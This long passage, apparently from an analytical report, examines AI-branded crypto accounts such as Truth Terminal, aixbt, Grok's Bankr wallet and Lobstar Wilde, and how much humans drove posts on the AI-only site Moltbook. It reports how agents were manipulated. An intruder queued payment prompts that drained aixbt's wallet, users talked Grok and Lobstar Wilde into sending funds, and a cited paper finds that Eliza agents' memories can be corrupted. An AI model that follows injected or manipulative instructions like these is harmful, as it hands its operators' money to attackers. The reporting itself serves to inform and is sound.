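In general, a seller gets the fraction Y/(Y + q) of the paper value. Someone who sells as many tokens as the pool holds gets half, and someone who sells nine times as many gets a tenth. The first sale in the table brought in $455,000 and took about $87 million off the market capitalization. Conversely, purchases of $2.07 million would double the price to a dollar and add $500 million to the market capitalization.

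These figures are for an immediate sale into one pool. A seller could also find buyers on big exchanges such as OKX and Bybit, or wait for new buyers and risk other holders selling first.

According to *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of market manipulation in memecoins, the platforms it drew on take a token's price and market capitalization from its liquidity pools, and a token without a pool has no price. One memecoin in the study, Potato, belonged to a group of tokens with a total supply of one, and its price was $55,000. Most of the others sold for less than a thousandth of a cent. A price alone is therefore nearly meaningless, and a market capitalization is useful only alongside the size of the pool.

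GOAT's pools are now small. On 24 November 2026 Solana Compass showed $523,000 of liquidity, a figure that normally counts both sides of the pools, so about half of it would be dollars. The largest wallet held 67 million tokens, worth about $680,000 on paper. Selling them all at once would have brought in about $190,000 by the formula. This is a rough estimate, since the same page lists the main Raydium pool alone at $1.02 million, which would raise the proceeds to about $290,000. The ten largest wallets held 48% of the supply, though these may belong to exchanges that hold tokens for thousands of customers.

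### What people gave the wallet

People got the chatbot to give them a Solana address and sent nearly two million GOAT to it, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. The gift was about 0.2% of the supply and was worth just under $600,000 when the market capitalization was $300 million, or 30 cents per token. This is consistent with another Blockworks article from the same week, which put the wallet above $500,000 and described the account as on its way to becoming "the first-ever AI millionaire".

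Truth Terminal's two million GOAT tokens are worth $1 million when the price is 50 cents, which corresponds to a market capitalization of $500 million. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, GOAT passed that level little more than a week after its launch, so the AI became a millionaire on paper at about that point. The same tokens were worth up to $2.7 million at the November peak, and would be worth about $20,000 in late November 2026.

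The label was more reasonable than it sounds if only the GOAT is counted. Selling two million tokens into the hypothetical pool above would have raised $833,000, compared with their paper value of $1 million. Whoever held the key could probably have sold most of the gift for cash in October 2024, because the holding was small compared with the supply.

The rest of the wallet was much harder to value. By late October it held more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value. Blockworks compared it to a billboard, and CoinDesk reported that several communities had sent it hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their tokens.

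SCOOP is the clearest example of the wallet's paper wealth. Fans searched the conversations between the two copies of Claude and found a passage describing a memecoin, with half the supply reserved for the speaker, "Tim". They launched the token and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal's wallet, where it soon overtook GOAT as the largest holding. Blockworks reported that the holding was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day.

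Without new buyers, the wallet could have sold its SCOOP for at most $2.2 million, half its paper value of $4.4 million. The pool could contain no more than the other half of the supply, and by the formula, a seller with as many tokens as the pool gets half their paper value. The real pool must have been much smaller, because some of the other half was in buyers' wallets. If it held a twentieth of the supply, selling the whole gift would have brought in about $400,000 and lowered the price by 99%.

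Truth Terminal could not buy or sell anything itself at the time because it could not sign transactions. Blockworks wrote that the big change would come if somebody gave it that power.

Ayrey also owned GOAT. CoinDesk reported that he told his followers he had kept his holding low so that greed would not capture his incentives. To his credit, he disclosed the amount on 21 October, and IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* puts it at 1.25 million tokens. At the market capitalization Fortune gave three days later, they were worth about $900,000. This was a small share of the supply but a lot of money for most people, and Ayrey also chose what the account published.

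### Fartcoin and the sale of January 2025

Fartcoin launched a week after GOAT. Truth Terminal had suggested a cryptocurrency about farts, and some of its followers created one on pump.fun, according to The Block. Fartcoin's market capitalization passed $1 billion within two months. McGrath noted that Dogecoin, the best-known memecoin, took eight years to reach that level. CoinMarketCap's *Fartcoin price* gives a peak of $2.61 on 19 January 2025 and showed a price of 21 cents at one point in 2026. An undated Solana Compass page lists the token at 7.7 cents, with a market capitalization of $77 million and $2.3 million of liquidity.

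According to CryptoRank, fans donated so much Fartcoin to Truth Terminal's wallet that it became the token's largest holder. The donations made the AI look far richer than its GOAT holdings had. When Fartcoin's market capitalization was $873 million, a headline on the crypto news site CoinGape valued the wallet at $25 million.

Some of these tokens were sold. According to a statement by Ayrey, summarised in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, he and a finance committee discussed in early January how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous offer for a private, or "over-the-counter", sale and completed it at noon on 21 January. The buyer had to agree not to sell in a way that would affect the price. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*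 quotes Ayrey's condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". CryptoRank reported that the deal included 15 million tokens and that the remaining Fartcoin, worth over $7.4 million, went to a new address.

Ayrey's concern about the market was reasonable. CoinMarketCap's 2026 page lists Fartcoin's liquidity as 5.8% of its market capitalization. If the ratio was the same in January 2025 and half the liquidity was in tokens, the pools contained about 29 million Fartcoin. Selling 15 million at once would then have brought in about two thirds of their paper value and cut the price by 57%, which would also have reduced the value of the wallet's remaining tokens. Buyers on large exchanges would have made the drop smaller. Still, there would have been little reason to seek a private buyer and attach conditions to the sale if the market could easily have absorbed the tokens.

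At the record price from two days earlier, 15 million tokens were worth $39 million. The parties to a private deal can agree on any price, so that figure is weak evidence of what the wallet received. Even at ten cents a token, the sale would have raised $1.5 million. The BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) therefore had a better basis for its headline than the articles of October 2024, because a large sale had taken place by the time it appeared. By Ayrey's account, though, he and a committee had decided on the sale.

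### The hijacking of Ayrey's account

In late October 2024, thieves took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a token called Infinite Backrooms (IB), named after his project. Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, attributes the theft to a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, often by impersonating the victim. The attacker then receives the codes that websites send by text message and can use them to reset passwords.

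The posts made it look as though Ayrey had launched IB himself. Its market capitalization reached $25 million and then fell by 98%. According to CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Creators X Hacked*, the wallet that created the token bought 124.6 million IB for $38,400 and sold them within 45 minutes for $602,500. If IB had a billion tokens, as GOAT and Fartcoin do, the thieves' share was worth about $3.1 million at the peak. Despite their inside knowledge, they received less than a fifth of that.

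The hackers did not take over Truth Terminal's own account, which warned followers that the links were scams and that it would never share links to tokens. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model came up with this warning or Ayrey, locked out of his own account, published it through the model's.

The thieves just had to take over a phone number, without tricking the model or stealing a private key. A login protected this way is only as safe as the phone company's customer service. If Truth Terminal's login had depended on the same number, the thieves could also have posted as the AI, to an audience that had already seen one of its endorsements make people rich. The buyers of IB were willing to act on Ayrey's word, so he was evidently part of the attraction for them. This does not fit well with the idea that the market was following an independent machine.

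### Who decided, and whether the posts moved the price

The ledger shows that tokens moved but not who decided to move them. In the Fartcoin sale, it shows that 15 million tokens left the wallet, when they left, and that the rest went to a new address. It doesn't show whether the new address belongs to the same owner, what the buyer paid if the payment went through a bank, or whether a committee met to discuss the offer. The account of the committee meeting comes from Ayrey, who is fairly believable here because a story in which the AI sold its own tokens would have been better publicity. Even the wallet's link to Truth Terminal comes from what the account and Ayrey published, not from the ledger.

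X shows when Truth Terminal posted its endorsement of GOAT, and the blockchain shows what people paid for the token before and after. Neither record shows whether the model made the choice itself. Blockworks called the choice "apparently independent". According to CoinDesk, Ayrey had said in July that the thinking behind the posts was the bot's own, but a question from him had prompted the endorsement.

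CoinDesk reports that GOAT's value rose from $1.8 million before Truth Terminal's endorsement to $300 million five days later, but these figures don't establish that the endorsement caused the rise. By the time GOAT reached $1.8 million, its price had already risen about ninetyfold from its low. CoinDesk dates the start of Truth Terminal's posts about the token to 11 October, yet it also quotes a post from 10 October in which the account was happy to see the meme take off. The $1.8 million figure may therefore already include the effect of an earlier post. That post was itself partly a reaction to the token's success, so the posts and the price influenced each other. GOAT's holders were constantly tagging the bot, and they had more reason to do so as the price rose.

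Economists deal with such problems through event studies, which compare an asset's price in a short window around an event with its likely price otherwise, estimated from similar assets. They do this for many events so that coincidences average out. For GOAT, a researcher could match every post that named the token, to the second, with trades on the ledger, and compare the price with those of other memecoins launched that week. This would be harder after the first days, because large exchanges record their customers' trades in their own books. Nobody appears to have published such a study of Truth Terminal's posts, so the case that they affected the price rests on before-and-after figures.

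IB was a new token with no history, and its market capitalization reached $25 million after the thieves who hijacked Ayrey's account posted about it there. The posts are by far the most likely explanation. This is some indirect evidence about GOAT, whose price plausibly also rose because of an endorsement from Truth Terminal, the more famous account. But GOAT had things that IB lacked, including weeks of press coverage and a link to Andreessen. He had not invested in GOAT, but his grant let traders advertise it as the first token with both venture capital and an AI behind it.

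The thieves' success also shows that a post could move a token's price without an AI having written it. To find out whether AI authorship added to the effect, a researcher would need to compare a model's posts with a person's posts to the same audience, when readers believed they knew which was which. Truth Terminal's history has no such comparison, and the hijacking is a poor substitute because the buyers thought they were reading Ayrey's posts.

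## How other AI-run accounts fared

After GOAT took off, developers rushed to give other language models accounts and tokens. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto agents' finances, reports that they had launched more than 17,000 agents on the platform Virtuals Protocol alone by September 2025. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm. Only a few of these agents became well known.

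### How a framework runs an account

So many agents could appear so quickly because agent frameworks do most of the work. One of the most popular, Eliza, came out of ai16z, a crypto investment project whose name is a play on Andreessen's firm, a16z. Its developers describe it in a paper by Gao, Walters and colleagues (2025), *Eliza*. One cycle of such an agent goes roughly like this:

1. A timer or a message from another user starts the cycle. The operator decides how often the agent posts and whom it answers.
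2. The software loads the character file, which sets out the agent's backstory, traits, knowledge and writing style, and names the model to use. The operator writes this file.
3. Small programs called providers add current information to the prompt, such as the time, token prices, the wallet's balance and facts from earlier conversations. One provider calculates how bored the agent should be, judging by recent messages. The operator decides which providers to install.
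4. The model reads all this and picks an action, such as writing a reply or placing an order to buy a token. It can pick only from the actions the operator has installed.
5. The software carries out the action.
6. Programs called evaluators extract facts from the exchange and save them to memory for later prompts. The operator can read and edit that memory.

The agent runs itself in the sense that its operator can be asleep during all six steps. But Gao and colleagues stress that every part of Eliza is an ordinary program "under the full control of its user". That control is a good reason to choose the software, though it seems somewhat inconsistent with advertisements for independent AI personalities.

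An Eliza agent needs a plugin to spend money. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins for Eliza, some of which let an agent trade or send tokens. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), a paper led by researchers at Princeton University, reports that even with such a plugin, Eliza keeps private keys and passwords away from the model, so the person who runs the software has them. The paper also found that outsiders could corrupt the memories that Eliza agents store.

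Virtuals Protocol takes a more commercial approach. Developers use the platform's tools to build an agent, which gets its own token. The token starts on a bonding curve like those on pump.fun. Buyers have to pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency, so buying any agent's token creates demand for VIRTUAL. The platform could therefore profit from a stream of new agents even if most of them failed.

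Even the developers' own remarks cast doubt on how much these agents did by themselves. Core contributors to Virtuals told Yu and colleagues that most agents on the platform had only basic connections to other software, with "not a ton" capable of anything advanced. Contributors to Eliza said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. These remarks are fairly credible because both teams had reasons to say the opposite. Yu and colleagues also examined ten prominent projects and found that only three traded with pooled money. Four had public wallets, but the researchers could not tell for any of them whether the software had started the transactions or a person had signed them.

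### aixbt

aixbt is an X account with a purple frog as its mascot, and it comments on the cryptocurrency market. It launched in November 2024 on Virtuals. Plisio's *AIXBT Explained*, an undated guide from a crypto payments company, names its creator only as rxbt and gives it about 450,000 followers.

aixbt had gained most of its followers by the following January. In *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path*, the crypto researcher Khemani (2025) counted over 300,000 after less than three months. He liked the account enough to say he would wear an aixbt hat, but he also tried to work out which parts of it were automated.

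aixbt almost certainly posted its replies without human approval. It answered more than 2,000 people a day, or one every 43 seconds around the clock, and published logs that showed each reply being generated. When Khemani asked it about football, it told him that Manchester City were competing with Liverpool for the league title. That had been true a year earlier, and a model whose training data ended then would make this mistake. The number of replies is better evidence that no person approved them than the football answer, which shows only that a model wrote that reply.

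The account's main posts, which traders watched most closely, appeared once an hour, at about ten past, without any log. The regular timing suggests a script, but a person could have written the posts and scheduled them. Outsiders therefore knew less about these posts than about the rest of the account.

Even if a model wrote all of the posts, the developer controlled what it read. Khemani pointed out that somebody had to choose which accounts and subjects it followed, and that projects might pay to have it shown more information about them. He thought it more likely that the developer only picked the sources. When a token called MIRA went from nothing to $70 million within hours, aixbt posted about it but misunderstood what the project did. Khemani saw this as the sort of mistake an autonomous bot would make, though people also make such mistakes about tokens that are a few hours old.

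The evidence on price effects is slightly better for aixbt than for Truth Terminal. According to a report cited by Khemani, a week of aixbt's posts caused price jumps, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million, but most of the tokens returned to their usual trading within hours. PIPPIN was an exception and rose by more than 600% after a post on 9 January 2025, but its founder had announced a new framework shortly before. The report covered only one week near the top of a boom, and readers may have bought simply because they expected other readers to buy.

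aixbt's own token had one use, which was to unlock a research tool. A user needed 600,000 tokens for access, worth over $200,000 when Khemani wrote. According to CryptoSlate's *aixbt by Virtuals*, the token peaked on 16 January 2025. CoinGecko's *AIXBT Price* gives a record of 94 cents, which makes $943 million for the billion tokens in existence, and a price of 1.2 cents at one point in 2026. At that price, 600,000 tokens would cost about $7,300.

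The account itself never controlled anything close to these sums. Yu and colleagues valued the assets aixbt managed at $3,393 on 30 November 2025, when 421,080 wallets held its token. They valued Truth Terminal's at $17,485, though this probably leaves out the address to which its remaining Fartcoin had moved.

### ai16z, Zerebro and Luna

The largest project of the boom was ai16z. It started in October 2024 as an investment fund with a trading agent built on Eliza, and modelled its decision-making on organisations whose token holders vote. In January 2025 it changed its name to ElizaOS to avoid confusion with the venture capital firm a16z. Yu and colleagues put the token's peak at $2.7 billion on 9 January 2025.

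The fund never held more than $23 million, so people who bought at the peak paid at least $118 for each dollar in it. By comparison, listed companies that hold cryptocurrency for their shareholders trade at one to three times the value of their holdings. Some buyers may have been betting on the framework, which many developers used, rather than on the fund. But the fund's value depended partly on the price of the ai16z token itself, which was one of its three largest holdings. By the end of November 2025, the agent managed about $139,000.

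Vader AI, an agent on Virtuals, was a more extreme case. Its token reached $143 million, while its treasury peaked at $27,470.

Yu and colleagues calculated gains and losses for the holders of eleven agent tokens on Solana up to the end of February 2026. Only two groups were ahead overall: holders of GOAT, the token used for Truth Terminal, by $24.1 million, and holders of the token for Zerebro, a meme-posting account in the style of Truth Terminal, by $8.4 million. Two thirds of Zerebro's 222,433 wallets had still lost money, and 1% of the profitable wallets took 79% of the profits.

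Luna, a virtual singer and dancer modelled on Korean pop idols, was the flagship agent of Virtuals. In January 2025 it had more than 950,000 followers on TikTok but only about 50,000 on X, so the crypto audience was either a small part of its following or followed it somewhere other than X. That month Luna gave a long video interview about its music, its opinions of humans and its "internships" at companies, though a person may have prepared some of the answers. Luna also advertised the Virtuals platform, which gained from demand for new agents.

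### Neuro-sama, which has no token

Neuro-sama, the most popular AI personality in this comparison, is not part of the crypto market. It is an animated character that streams live on Twitch and on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. A language model generates its lines and a synthetic voice reads them aloud. Vedal, a pseudonymous British programmer, first built it to play the rhythm game osu! and later gave it speech. He appears openly as its developer and often argues with it on air.

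Neuro-sama has about a million followers on Twitch and slightly more on Bilibili. Its income comes from viewers, many of whom pay monthly to subscribe to Vedal's Twitch channel, now the third most subscribed in the site's history. Subscribers get a show and a few small perks. Their subscriptions don't gain value when more people join, so they have no financial reason to exaggerate how independent or clever the character is. Neuro-sama's popularity is therefore better evidence than GOAT's price that people enjoy what a model writes, although many viewers also come for Vedal.

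Live speech also leaves less room for curation. Viewers would notice if Neuro-sama took a minute to answer, so Vedal can't read twenty remarks and discard nineteen, whereas Ayrey could take an hour to choose a branch. Vedal does decide how the character is trained and filtered, and software can generate several answers and block the bad ones within a second or two. Even so, the audience sees something much closer to the model's ordinary output.

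| Account | Followers | Main source of money | Token's peak | Later value | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aixbt | about 450,000 on X | Token | $943 million, January 2025 | $12 million in 2026 | rxbt, who controls what the model reads |
| ai16z | not established | Token and a fund | $2.7 billion, January 2025 | at least 88% below its peak | Eliza's developers, with votes by token holders |
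| Zerebro | not established | Token | not established | at least 88% below its peak | not established |
| Luna | 950,000 on TikTok and 50,000 on X in January 2025 | Token | not established | not established | Virtuals' flagship agent |
| Neuro-sama | about 1 million on Twitch and 1.1 million on Bilibili | Viewers | no token | no token | Vedal, openly; still streaming in 2026 |

No new account with a token seems to have reached a comparable size in 2026. Virtuals averaged about 50 new agents a day in the eleven months to September 2025, but BeInCrypto (2026) reported that only one or two tokens a day launched there in early 2026. Lobstar Wilde attracted the most attention of any agent that winter by giving its money away.

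### How many agents succeeded

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by its successes because its failures are out of sight. Suppose each of the 17,000 agents on Virtuals had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going viral, regardless of how good it was. About 17 would go viral. Journalists would write about them, investors would study them to explain their success, and hardly anyone would hear of the rest. Someone who knew only the famous ones might conclude that AI is very good at attracting money.

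The success rate is hard to calculate, but the available counts give an upper limit. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, a 2025 study since updated with data for 1 September 2026, Shen, Zhang and colleagues found 979 tokens from AI-related crypto projects that still had a market value. Only 25 were worth more than $100 million. If all 25 had been agents from Virtuals, the success rate there would be one in 680. The real rate must be far lower, because the 25 come from the whole industry, and most of the industry's value is in infrastructure such as blockchains and networks that rent out computing power. The median token had a market value of $234,000, and two fifths were worth less than $100,000.

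These figures include only tokens that CoinGecko lists. Its AI categories had 1,837 listings, so even if all of them had come from Virtuals, about nine in ten of the platform's agents would be missing. The study also excludes listings that CoinGecko classes only as AI memecoins, which leaves out some tokens of joke accounts. Including these 216 listings would not change the overall results much, since they were worth $497 million in total.

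Of 275 tokens with a market value in April 2025, 195 were still trading in September 2026. Shen and colleagues also followed a smaller set of projects individually. Together, the survivors that still had a price had kept 76% of their value, while the median survivor had kept 21.8%. The group figure is much higher because the blockchain NEAR Protocol and Venice.ai, whose token had become twelve times as valuable, made up 70% of the remaining value. Without them, the group had kept 38%.

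Measuring from April 2025 also understates the losses, because the sector had peaked in January. Yu and colleagues measured from the peaks and found that agent tokens had fallen by 93% on average, and all by at least 88%. The two studies cover different tokens, but their results agree quite well. A token that lost two thirds of its value between January and April, then kept 21.8% of the rest, would end up 93% below its peak. The wider market's decline accounts for only some of this. SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, fell by 54% from its high to its low in the same period.

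The Virtuals platform did better than most of the agents on it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) looked at 13 agent projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% of their combined value. Most of the tokens tied to particular applications were worth less than $1 million.

The typical token buyer lost a small amount of money. Yu and colleagues examined 925,323 wallets and found that 62% had lost money. In ai16z, the most popular of the eleven tokens, the median wallet was down $3.93. Meanwhile, 2,590 wallets together made $1.81 billion, or 81% of all the gains.

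Yu and colleagues' headline figure, a combined loss of $191.7 million, is less reliable. Multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets shows that about $166 million of the loss comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 1% of the wallets. One of those wallets supposedly lost $56.7 million. The method counts every token that arrives in a wallet as a purchase at that day's price, so a founder who received free tokens that then collapsed in price would appear to have lost a large sum. The medians are much less sensitive to this problem.

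Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 17,000 agents kept an audience, rather than a token price. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of AI agents that post online, has the nearest figure. It found 181,946 agent accounts, most of which stopped after a handful of posts. This low success rate makes the fame of Truth Terminal or aixbt a poor guide to what the next agent will achieve. It doesn't show that models are worse than people at this, because most human-made memecoins also fail and most accounts that people start are probably abandoned too.

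### Money lost and given away

Some agents lost money they controlled. At 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025, an intruder got into the dashboard that aixbt's operator used to control it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the intruder queued two prompts telling the agent to send money, and 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, left its wallet.

The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* quotes the operator as saying that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation". This is fair if he meant that nobody on X had prompted the bot to send the money. But the agent seems to have followed the intruder's instructions as though they had come from its operator. Since the thief could order a payment through the dashboard, the operator could presumably do the same in normal operation.

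Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, started an agent called Lobstar Wilde on 20 February 2026. The name played on the lobster emblem of OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. Pash gave the agent an X account and $50,000 in SOL and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

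A user then wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL (a few hundred dollars) for treatment. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued them at $441,000. Both are paper values, since selling that many tokens would have pushed the price down.

Pash said the agent had crashed and restarted, and no longer had information about what its wallet contained. This is plausible, since a model has its balance only if the software puts it in the prompt. It explains the size of the gift better than the decision to make one. A limit on single payments, which was up to Pash to set, would have prevented most of the loss even if the model had accepted the whole story about the uncle.

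One of these wallets nominally belongs to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that on 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankr, a bot that creates tokens in response to posts on X, launched it. Bankr links X accounts to wallets, and it treated Grok as DRB's creator, entitled to a share of the trading fees. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr creates these wallets automatically, so Grok could acquire one without anyone at xAI requesting it.

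Within hours, a user got Grok to hand over about 4 ether of the fees, the crypto newsletter Bankless reported. By the time Bankr stopped responding to Grok, it had launched 17 tokens in this way. People still kept trading DRB, to which Grok had contributed only the name, and the wallet collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

In 2026, someone found another way to trigger a payment and took DRB worth $155,000 to $200,000 from the wallet. Bankr's developer said 80% had been returned and that he would discuss the rest with DRB holders.

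## Moltbook and the measurement of human involvement

Moltbook is a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. Because it publishes the time of every post, researchers could look for signs of human involvement across thousands of accounts without relying on what the operators said.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 after having an AI model write all the code. The site works like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while people can only read.

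### How an agent joined and posted

Most of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that gives a language model access to its owner's files, browser and messaging apps. People mainly used it as a personal assistant. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that owners added an agent to Moltbook by giving it a name and posting a message on X to claim it.

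After that, OpenClaw ran the model on a timer. At each "heartbeat", it sent the model a prompt and a checklist, and the model could browse the feed, post, comment, vote or do nothing. Moltbook's instruction file called for at least four hours between visits, but owners could set their own interval, and the site nominally allowed a post every 30 minutes.

People had written much of what the model read before it posted. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, describes three files on the owner's side, which set out the agent's personality and beliefs, its posting routine and its memory. It calls the result "delegated agency". Moltbook's own file also suggested topics, including something the agent had helped "your human" with that day and the life of an agent, so an agent that mused about being an AI might have been following the site's suggestion.

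### A lobster religion, a token and a sale

Within days, posts about machine consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a religion called Crustafarianism had spread far beyond the site. The religion's founding post read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Either a person or a model could easily have thought of the theme, since OpenClaw had a lobster emblem and had briefly been called Moltbot. eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots* describes another viral post, in which an agent appeared to urge others to create a secret encrypted language. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the site the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

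A token called MOLT launched alongside the site and rose more than 1,800% within a day. The rise sped up after Marc Andreessen, whose grant had helped make Truth Terminal famous, followed Moltbook's account on X. As with GOAT, the token's holders could profit from a story about machines acting for themselves.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta's AI research unit, and Meta praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents. The site stayed open. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, tracked it until 6 October and found that weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. In October, agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen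 new agents joined each day.

### 17,000 owners

On 31 January, researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. The site set no limit on registrations, so anyone could add millions more with a short script. A person could also post as an agent by sending an ordinary web request, and the site had no way to distinguish an AI from "a human with a script". The exposed keys would also have let strangers post as other people's agents.

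Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. The ratio of 88 agents to each owner is weak evidence for this, because it mostly reflects how easy it was to create empty accounts. When Luo and colleagues collected their data on 2 February, only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had ever posted. That is little more than one posting agent for each of the 17,000 owners, though some owners may have had many and others none.

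The ease of posting as an agent is more damaging to the site's claims, because nobody can be sure a model wrote any particular post from those first days. In February Moltbook added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person. According to 10a Labs, people can still get past it if they solve it by hand or give it to a model.

### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) is the most direct attempt to estimate how much people intervened. Li collected all 226,938 public posts from the site's first fourteen days and 447,043 comments, about a ninth of all comments. The posts and comments came from 55,932 agents.

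The idea behind the study is that an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent whenever they are free and interested. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts twice a day.

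Suppose an agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours apart. The mean gap is 4.0 hours. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is √0.005, or about 0.07 hours. Dividing this by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.02. A second agent's gaps of 0.2, 9, 1 and 5.8 hours also average 4.0 hours, but their standard deviation is about 3.6 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.90.

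Li sorted the accounts into five classes:

| Coefficient of variation | Class | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats the first two classes as autonomous and the last two as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 82% of accounts posted too rarely to classify, so Li labels about 3% of all accounts autonomous and 10% human-influenced.

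The invented agent with a coefficient of 0.90 would count as mixed. For small samples, however, many statisticians divide the sum of the squared distances by one less than the number of gaps. This raises the agent's coefficient to 1.04, which would classify it as human-influenced. The classification of an account with few posts can therefore depend on which divisor the analyst uses.

### Tracing the viral posts

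Li then searched for keywords from six themes that had attracted attention, found the earliest post or comment on each, and checked how regularly its author posted. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after an outage in early February. The site reset every agent's login key during the outage, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected that themes would fade after the outage if they depended on people.

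| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular or very irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular or very irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular or very irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
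| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concludes that the posts behind the headlines about machine consciousness were mostly human performances staged through AI agents.

The tracing is weaker evidence for this than it seems, though it may well be true. Only four of the six first authors had a timing class. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

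The first post to contain a keyword may also not be the one that made a theme popular. Li's keywords for consciousness include "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers such sophisticated content a sign that a human wrote it, but language models in 2026 could easily write about error correction. An absurd religion is no better a sign of human authorship, because two copies of Claude had produced the goatse scripture two years earlier.

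Use of "my human" fell almost fourfold after the outage, even though Li attributes the phrase to the site's own instructions. A theme can therefore decline steeply without people having pushed it. The novelty may have worn off.

### The outage as a natural experiment

Li's main test of the timing method is the outage, a natural experiment, meaning an event that affects groups differently without a researcher arranging it. Li relies on it because there was no list of accounts known to be automatic or human-prompted against which to check the method. The other signs Li examined, such as promotional language and throwaway owner accounts, had almost no relationship with timing.

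In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that people brought their agents back first. But in the same paper, Li reports that 47.9% of authors were autonomous in the three days after the restart, up from 9.2% before the outage, and attributes this to automatic agents resuming before people did. These explanations can't both be right. The second is especially doubtful because the keys had been reset, so automatic agents also needed their owners to reconnect them.

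The outage could have produced some of the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for four days, goes silent for 44 hours because the site is down, and then posts every four hours for another week. The long gap raises its coefficient from 0 to 1.06, so Li's thresholds would classify this automatic agent as human-influenced. Li reports removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention adjusting for the outage.

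This could also explain why the first accounts to return looked irregular. Many of them had presumably posted before the outage, so their records included the long gap, unlike those of accounts that joined later. The share of autonomous accounts is much higher in periods that exclude the outage. It was still 39.3% for 7–10 February, compared with 15.3% for the whole fortnight. Some of this difference may come from using shorter periods, but it is large enough to suggest that the headline figure of 54.8% is too high.

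The length of the outage is uncertain. Li calls it 44 hours but gives a start and an end that are 68 hours apart. Moving the start a day later would make the gap 44 hours, but Li also counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down with either start date. The site may have been only partly offline. Li warns that errors may remain because the work took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

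### What else can change the timing

Irregular posting has many causes besides a person's prompts. OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so an agent stops posting when the owner closes the laptop. An agent that posts every half hour for eight hours a day and then goes silent for sixteen has a coefficient of about 2.6, well into the very irregular class.

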